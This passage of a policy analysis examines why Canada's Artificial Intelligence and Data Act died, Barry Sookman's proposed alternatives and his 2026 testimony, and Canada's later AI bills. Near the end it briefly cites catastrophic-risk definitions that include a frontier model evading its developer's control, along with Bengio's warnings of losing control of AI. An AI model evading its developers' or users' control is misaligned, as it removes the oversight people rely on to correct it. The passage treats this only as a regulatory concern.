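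The EU's delay gives Sookman's advice some support. If Canada had copied the European rules and timetable, its companies might have had to comply before their European competitors did. But the EU only postponed its high-risk duties, and its duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Canada should have had no law.

It also suggests an advantage of the kind of statute Sookman opposed. The EU had to pass an amending law to change its dates, whereas Canada's cabinet could have delayed AIDA's provisions without a vote in Parliament, because the bill let cabinet set the dates they came into force.

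### How the bill died

INDU held its last scheduled meeting with witnesses on 14 February 2024, according to The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations*. By then the Assembly of First Nations was warning that the government could end up in court because it had not consulted First Nations on a nation-to-nation basis. Clause-by-clause review began on 8 April. Later that month, a letter to the minister, *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back* (2024), called the committee's study "hasty, confusing, and rushed".

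The committee got stuck on a different part of the bill, the new privacy tribunal, which would have reviewed the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. The parties disagreed about whether to keep it. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, told the committee that they had worked productively "up to the tribunal" and then reached an impasse (openparliament.ca). According to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, a website that follows AI legislation, the committee paused its review on 29 May 2024 and returned to the bill only once, on 26 September.

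On 21 November, the committee confirmed that the study would stay paused until at least February 2025. It still had many amendments to consider, and the parties remained divided over the tribunal and had substantial concerns about AIDA, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024). Committees normally take clauses in order, and AIDA was in clause 39, after the privacy act and the tribunal. The committee therefore probably never reached AIDA or voted on Champagne's amendments to it.

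On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. This ended the session, and Bill C-27 died because it had not yet passed. The House could have voted to revive it in the next session, but in *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025), the law firm Fasken judged that unlikely in the political climate. Fasken also thought the controversy over AIDA made the bill unlikely to return unchanged, despite broad agreement on the need for privacy reform.

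Other accounts emphasize different causes. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, linked the act's end to a "historic bout of political turbulence". Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* pointed to the surprise and the lack of consultation that Scassa had also noted. Both help explain why AIDA had few defenders, but the prorogation would have killed the bill even if everyone had supported it.

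There is little evidence that Sookman caused the bill to die. He had urged the committee to drop AIDA, but so had others, and the dispute that stalled the review was about privacy enforcement. AIDA's critics may have contributed indirectly, because their demands for detail led to the amendments and a longer study, which left less time to pass the bill. Sookman does not seem to have commented publicly when it died.

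## What did Sookman want in place of AIDA?

Sookman's first choice was to remove AIDA from Bill C-27. In his post of 12 November 2023, he proposed that the committee do this during clause-by-clause review, and that ISED then hold a full consultation and develop a new approach. He wanted the public to debate which AI systems need regulation at all. The government's meetings, most of them private, had focused on the bill as it stood.

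In case the committee went ahead anyway, he listed thirteen repairs.

### Two ideas from the House of Lords

The two changes Sookman recommended most strongly came from the UK's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced it in the House of Lords in November 2023 without government backing. In *UK AI Regulation Bill*, Sookman (2023) called the bill "an example of a model agile law", though he did not endorse all of it.

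The first idea was to have Parliament vote on regulations. Under the Lords bill, the most important regulations needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament, and either House could annul other regulations. A similar rule in AIDA would have answered Sookman's complaint that members of Parliament would never vote on the act's real content. It would also have been easy to draft, because Canada's Interpretation Act already defines a regulation "subject to affirmative resolution of Parliament" as one that takes effect only after both Houses approve it.

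But a vote of this kind is a weak check. Members can accept or reject a regulation but not amend it, and the British Parliament very rarely rejects one. In Canada, such a vote would also have given a veto to the Senate, whose members are appointed. Each important update would have needed two votes, so the government would have lost some of the speed it wanted.

The second idea was to put guiding principles in the statute. The Lords bill would have created an AI Authority and required it to consider safety, transparency, fairness and redress. Under the bill's principles, businesses should test their AI thoroughly and avoid unlawful discrimination. Any burden on them should be proportionate to the benefits, taking into account whether it "enhances UK international competitiveness". Sookman told INDU that this last consideration was "completely missing" from AIDA.

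But the Authority would only have had to "have regard to" these principles, and ministers could have amended them by regulation. Sookman later criticized Champagne's amendments for a similar weakness. The principles would have given courts and companies some sense of the law's aims, but no detailed requirements.

The bill did not become law. Holmes, in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election*, wrote that it had passed all its Lords stages and was about to go to the Commons when the prime minister called the 2024 election. He reintroduced it unchanged on 4 March 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no progress after first reading.

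### The other repairs

Sookman wanted AIDA to let several ministers make regulations in their own fields. The justice minister would handle courts, police, human rights and online content, while the health and labour ministers would handle health care and employment. He wanted the AI and Data Commissioner to report to Parliament and to coordinate and oversee AI regulation across the government.

He also wanted companies to have a right to appeal the minister's enforcement orders on questions of law and on mixed questions, which concern how a legal test applies to particular facts. Most disputes under AIDA would probably have been mixed, such as whether a particular hiring program poses a serious risk of imminent harm. Sookman told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the proposed privacy tribunal could not correct mistakes on mixed questions, which would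 make many privacy decisions "virtually unappealable".

Several of Sookman's proposed changes would have made AIDA milder. He proposed aligning its fines with those in the product safety act, having an independent tribunal assess administrative penalties, limiting criminal offences to people who acted knowingly, and leaving anonymized data to the privacy bill. But he also asked the committee to consider broadening AIDA to cover harm to organizations and critical infrastructure.

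### Hub-and-spoke regulation

The most ambitious part of his plan was hub-and-spoke regulation, in which the agencies that already regulate each field would also regulate AI in that field. A central body would set standards and policies, coordinate the agencies, represent Canada abroad and deal with any gaps.

Sookman wanted AI to be regulated the way microchips are. Chips are in almost everything, yet governments did not create "super ministries" to regulate them. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission regulates chips in nuclear plants, Transport Canada and provincial ministries regulate them in cars, and privacy commissioners oversee computers that process personal information.

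The comparison works well for AI that does one job. A program that reads X-rays raises mostly medical questions, and Health Canada knows more about those than ISED does. It works less well for a large language model that thousands of companies build into their products. If the model has a dangerous flaw, the bank regulator and the health regulator will each see only part of the problem, and neither may have authority over the company that can fix it. Governments also regulate some chips by capability as well as use. Sookman's own list includes export controls, and American controls on advanced AI chips depend partly on how powerful the chips are.

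In the same November 2023 post, Sookman wrote that existing laws might have significant gaps for "dual use frontier models", which people could use to create biological hazards or mass disinformation, and that a specific law could fill those gaps.

His 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute gave more detailed examples. The first imagines that Champagne decides Health Canada is not regulating AI medical devices adequately. Sookman argued that any new rules would then have to come from ISED, which would split the regulation of devices between two bodies. This is his weakest example, because Champagne's amendments excluded medical devices from the health care class, and nothing in AIDA would have stopped the cabinet from tightening the device rules under the Food and Drugs Act.

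His example of the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, is stronger, because the amendments plainly covered decisions about loans and insurance. OSFI has also shown that an existing regulator can deal with AI without a new statute, by issuing Guideline E-23, which tells financial institutions how to manage the risks of their models, including AI models. But OSFI's main job is to keep those institutions sound, and a lending model that turns down qualified women might be profitable and pose no threat to the bank.

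Sookman wanted the Canadian Human Rights Commission to handle algorithmic discrimination. He told INDU that algorithms discriminate partly because developers train them on data that reflects existing discrimination, so one body should deal with both. Otherwise, the Commission would handle "older discrimination" while ISED handled the algorithmic kind.

The Canadian Human Rights Act, however, mainly covers the federal government and federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telephone companies. Provincial and territorial laws cover most other private employers. An applicant rejected by a bank that used the résumé-screening program could complain to the federal commission, but one rejected by an Ontario supermarket that used it would have to go to Ontario's tribunal. Across the country, the same program could come under fourteen human rights laws, and a federal hub could not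 give orders to the provincial bodies.

Sookman acknowledged part of this problem. He said the Commission needed "the power to deal with all discrimination that's currently not covered", although moments earlier he had said the existing act gave ample authority to make regulations. Extending the Commission's reach to most private employers would also have raised the same question of provincial jurisdiction that he had used against AIDA.

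He also conceded that existing agencies might lack the expertise to find bias while a company is designing a system, or to monitor it afterwards. He proposed investing in those agencies. That would have kept knowledge of each field in one place, but it weakens his complaint that AIDA would require "massive hirings" at ISED, because several agencies would have had to compete for the same AI specialists, and smaller ones might have struggled to get any.

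The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also thought AIDA was too vague, but it wanted a more prescriptive law on the European model. Such a law would have met Sookman's demand that Parliament itself decide what to regulate. But he also thought European rules were too heavy and out of step with those of the United States.

### Britain and the United States as models

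In 2023 Sookman could point to two large trading partners that seemed to be using the hub-and-spoke model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave AI tasks to many federal departments and created a White House council to coordinate them. The British government had chosen to rely on existing regulators. Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner who testified alongside Sookman, told INDU that Britain was giving those regulators the powers they needed and letting them run sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new AI products.

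President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025. This shows a risk in Sookman's advice to follow the United States, because a new president can reverse an executive order in a day. Britain has been steadier but has done little to establish a hub in law. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records Lord Holmes asking in November 2025 when the government would publish its consultation on AI legislation and when it would introduce a bill.

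### Copyright and AI training

Sookman also preferred existing copyright law, which he thought set an adequate standard. Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois member of INDU, asked him in November 2023 about protection for artists. He answered that training a model involves reproducing works, which is on its face an infringement, but that this is "always subject to a fair dealing exception".

Canadian courts apply fair dealing in two steps. They first ask whether the copying was for a purpose listed in the Copyright Act, such as research, private study or education. If it was, they ask whether the dealing was fair, considering its purpose and character, how much the person copied, what alternatives existed, the nature of the work and the dealing's effect on it. An AI developer could argue that training is research, which the Supreme Court of Canada interprets broadly. A publisher could answer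 that the developer copied millions of entire works to build a product that competes with them.

Fair dealing is therefore flexible but hard to predict. At the same hearing, Sookman criticized the privacy bill for open-ended tests, such as what is "appropriate", because businesses would not know how to comply. A start-up deciding whether to train a model on news articles has a similar problem, although it can consult decades of court decisions.

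When Sookman testified, the government was consulting on a text and data mining exception, which would let people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Japan, Singapore and the European Union have such exceptions, and the EU lets rights holders opt out of its exception for commercial uses. Supporters argue that copying a work to find statistical patterns is not a substitute for reading it. They add that small developers cannot afford to license millions of works or defend a lawsuit, and that without an exception training will move to countries that allow it. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, University of Ottawa law professor Geist (2026) told INDU that Canada should consider an exception "to keep us competitive".

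The main argument against an exception is that creators could no longer refuse the use of their work or charge for it. Sookman presented the consultation as a question of balance between creators and AI developers, but his preference for the existing law favours the rights holders who make up much of his copyright practice. That law leaves developers at risk of being sued, which gives them a reason to buy licences.

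Sookman thought existing law had gaps. In his 2024 paper, he criticized Champagne's amendments for lacking the EU act's copyright provisions for general-purpose models. Geist wants something similar, a law requiring developers to disclose which works they used so that creators can ask to have them removed.

The courts may settle some of this. The Toronto Star and other Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024 over the use of their articles. On 24 November 2026 Sookman published a comment on an appeal in the case. The appeal concerns whether an Ontario court can hear the claim, not whether training is fair dealing. It matters for his position because Canadian fair dealing can set the standard for American developers only if Canadian courts can hear such claims and Canadian copyright law applies to copying that may have taken place on servers abroad.

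### Sookman's return to INDU in 2026

Sookman's second appearance on AI was for INDU's study of the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in Canada's strategic industries, and he posted his statement on 2 June 2026. AIDA had lapsed well over a year earlier, and he was now less concerned with Parliament's role than with how quickly Canadians could get and use new technology.

Sookman wanted Canada to regulate only serious risks, and to regulate "the uses" of AI rather than the technology. He also wanted it to rely on international risk management standards and on rules that companies already follow elsewhere, except the EU AI Act. He argued that rules unique to Canada would delay products or keep them out, because Canada is not the most important market for most AI companies, and they launch first where they expect the most business and the easiest compliance.

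His examples came from American states, which have passed laws on political deepfakes, child safety, chatbots, training data and high-impact automated decisions. He said he was not recommending any particular one. Some overlap with AIDA. For example, he listed laws against algorithmic discrimination, including through dynamic pricing, and the amended AIDA would have covered a program that sets gym prices. He thus disagreed with AIDA partly over whose rules to follow and who should enforce them, not only over which uses of AI should be regulated.

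State laws are also an unreliable model. They differ from one another, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. A Canadian law based on a state statute could remain in force after courts strike down the original.

Sookman urged caution about increasingly autonomous frontier systems, the most advanced AI models, when they may pose catastrophic risks. He defined such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

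- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Sookman cited a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents, and a New York law with similar aims. These laws apply to developers because of what their models might do, before anyone uses the models for a particular purpose. The exception departs from his rule against regulating the technology, but with good reason, because a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous whichever sector it was built for.

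### Does regulation create trust, and does trust matter?

In November 2023, Sookman wrote that regulation "may increase trust and confidence in AI technologies" but could also impede innovation. In 2026 he rejected the assumption that Canadians will adopt AI only if new regulation makes them trust it. The two statements are compatible if trust has little effect on adoption, which is roughly what he now argues. He says people worry about AI but use it anyway "because it is useful".

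Adoption figures give him some support. Statistics Canada found that the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services doubled from 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2% in the second quarter of 2025. AIDA died during that period and nothing replaced it. But Eurostat found that the share of EU enterprises using AI also rose, from about 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, while the AI Act was coming into force. The two surveys measure different things, so they cannot show which region did better, but they suggest that adoption can grow quickly with or without a general AI law.

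Sookman also argued that the EU has gained no measurable advantage in AI adoption from the trust its law was meant to create. It is too early to judge this, because the law's postponed duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

His other example was the legal profession, which has invested heavily in AI even though the models sometimes invent facts. But lawyers work under strict professional rules, and law societies have statutory powers to discipline them. Clients may accept a lawyer's use of AI partly because they know someone is accountable for it. The example shows that adoption does not need a law specific to AI, but it is weak evidence of how people behave in fields without a regulator.

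### Geist and Bengio

Geist had appeared before the same study on 23 March 2026. He agreed with Sookman about AIDA, saying that Bill C-27 had "always felt like a rushed response" and that reviving it under a new name would repeat the mistake. But he wanted a modern privacy law and an AI Transparency Act soon. The transparency act would require companies to publish their policies and report on government requests to target users or remove content. Citing the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, he said a minister should not have to meet OpenAI's executives to learn when the company bans users or alerts the police.

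Geist told members that a lack of transparency reduces public trust, which is a different claim from the one Sookman rejected. People can distrust a chatbot and still use it every day. Geist's proposal would be worth considering even if it had no effect on adoption, because it would let the public and Parliament see how companies handle dangerous users.

Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, testified in the same session as Geist. He has warned for years that humans could lose control of advanced AI. In February 2024 he had urged INDU to pass a law quickly even if it was imperfect, almost the opposite of Sookman's advice. By 2026 the two had some common ground, since Sookman's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. But Bengio sees such risks as the main reason to regulate, while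 Sookman sees them as an exception to a general policy of restraint.

### Federal AI law in December 2026

Canada still has no general AI statute. Prime Minister Mark Carney's government has instead introduced several narrower bills. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told the news agency that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out, much as critics had said of AIDA.

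Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* says it keeps the privacy reforms in Bill C-27 but does not bring back AIDA. Organizations would have to be transparent about automated systems that make significant decisions about people, and fines could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue, as Lethbridge News Now reported. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, introduced the bill on 15 June, according to the Parliament of Canada (2026). It was still pending in September, when Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the fall session would determine whether it passed.

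Having separate laws for online harms and privacy, and no single act for all of AI, is close to what Sookman wanted, but the enforcement plan is not. A new commission would enforce both bills, and Nichols (2026) reported Solomon's commitment to it in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. OpenMedia, an advocacy group, objects in *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) that the commission would take oversight of private-sector privacy away from the independent Privacy Commissioner and report to the minister responsible for attracting AI investment. Sookman had made a similar objection to ISED's role under AIDA.

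Solomon said in June that the bills gave the government the tools to deal with what was undermining public trust in AI (The Logic, 2026). Six weeks later he asked Canadians for their views on AI transparency (The Canadian Press, *Human or AI bot?*, 2026), so more rules may follow.

Legislation has dealt less with frontier systems. In September Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November Solomon expressed concern about the "frontier of AI" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). But neither C-34 nor C-36 targets the catastrophic risks for which Sookman made his exception, and Canada has no counterpart to the California law he cited.
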